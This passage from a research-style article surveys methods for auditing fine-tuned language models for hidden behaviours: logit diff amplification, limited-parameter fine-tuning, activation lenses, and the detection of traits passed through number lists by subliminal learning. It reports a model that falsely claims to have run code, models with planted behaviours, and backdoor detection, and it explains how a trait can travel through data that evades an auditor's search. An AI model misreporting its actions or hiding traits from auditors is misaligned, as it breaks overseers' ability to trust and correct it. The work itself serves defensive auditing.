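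*Diff Mining* (2026) describes an earlier version of this idea, logit diff amplification, which makes rare behaviours appear more often. Amplification could also help with word counts. If it raised a telltale word from one answer in 10,000 to one in 100, an auditor would need about 300 answers instead of 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the word at least once. The auditor would also have to amplify harmless fine-tuned models for comparison, because the method could make a minor verbal tic look like an obsession.

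Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. They train it on blatant examples of the behaviour while allowing only a small share of the trainable parameters to change, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn it faster than one that doesn't.

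The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. After training with 5% of the parameters, it showed this behaviour 64% as strongly as after unrestricted training. The figure was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, although the researchers had first selected models that showed their planted behaviour clearly.

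This test requires the auditor to name the behaviour in advance, so it can't replace a search for unexpected behaviours. A word count could suggest what to test. For example, if a model used "ran" and "output" unusually often in conversations where it couldn't run code, the auditor could train it on examples of false claims and see how quickly it learned. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

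*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers had never compared methods that use a model's weights with methods that use its activity, and that the published scores measure different things. A 91% success rate at naming a training subject and a 93% detection rate for backdoors don't show that the two methods are equally good. It is therefore hard to say which of these methods an auditor should try first.

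### A trait in lists of numbers

The auditing game was solvable partly because the training data described the biases in plain words. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that never mentions it, an effect they call subliminal learning. For instance, a model can acquire a preference for cats by training on lists of numbers generated by a model with that preference, even though an auditor who searched those lists for "cat" would find nothing.

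The trait can still appear in what the second model writes. Minder and colleagues examined a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had acquired a preference for cats in this way, and the agent noticed that it favoured cats in trivia. The Activation Difference Lens made the trait obvious before the agent asked a question, because its top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". This was the only openly available model with a reliable preference of this kind, so the result may not hold for others.

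It would be more useful to detect the trait in the numbers, before anyone trains on them. Zur and colleagues proposed that this is possible because of token entanglement, in which a change that makes one token more likely also makes certain unrelated tokens more likely. This could happen in the model's last layer, where a token's score depends on how well its row w matches the internal state h. Suppose a love of cats shifts h a small distance ε in the direction of the row for "cat". The score of a number n, which is w_n · h, then changes by

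ε × (w_n · w_cat)

A vocabulary has far more tokens than h has dimensions, so the rows can't all be perpendicular. If a number's row points partly in the same direction as the row for "cat", that number becomes slightly more likely whenever "cat" does. A cat-loving model might therefore write some numbers more often than other models do, and an auditor could count those numbers.

Such a count could be sensitive. If each of 1,000 possible numbers appears about 1,000 times in an ordinary model's lists, and one of them appears 1,200 times in a cat-loving model's lists, the rise is about 4.3 standard deviations. That would remain significant after a strict correction for testing 1,000 numbers, provided the extra uses don't come from a few repetitive lists. To connect the number with cats, though, the auditor would also need to know which tokens are entangled in that model.

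Schrodi and colleagues later found evidence that token entanglement doesn't fully explain subliminal learning. Normal number frequencies therefore don't prove that a dataset is safe to train on. Researchers could measure how much the frequencies matter by selecting lists so that each number appears as often as it does in an ordinary model's lists, and training a new model on them. If the new model still learned to prefer cats, something else in the lists, such as the order of the numbers, would have to transmit the trait.
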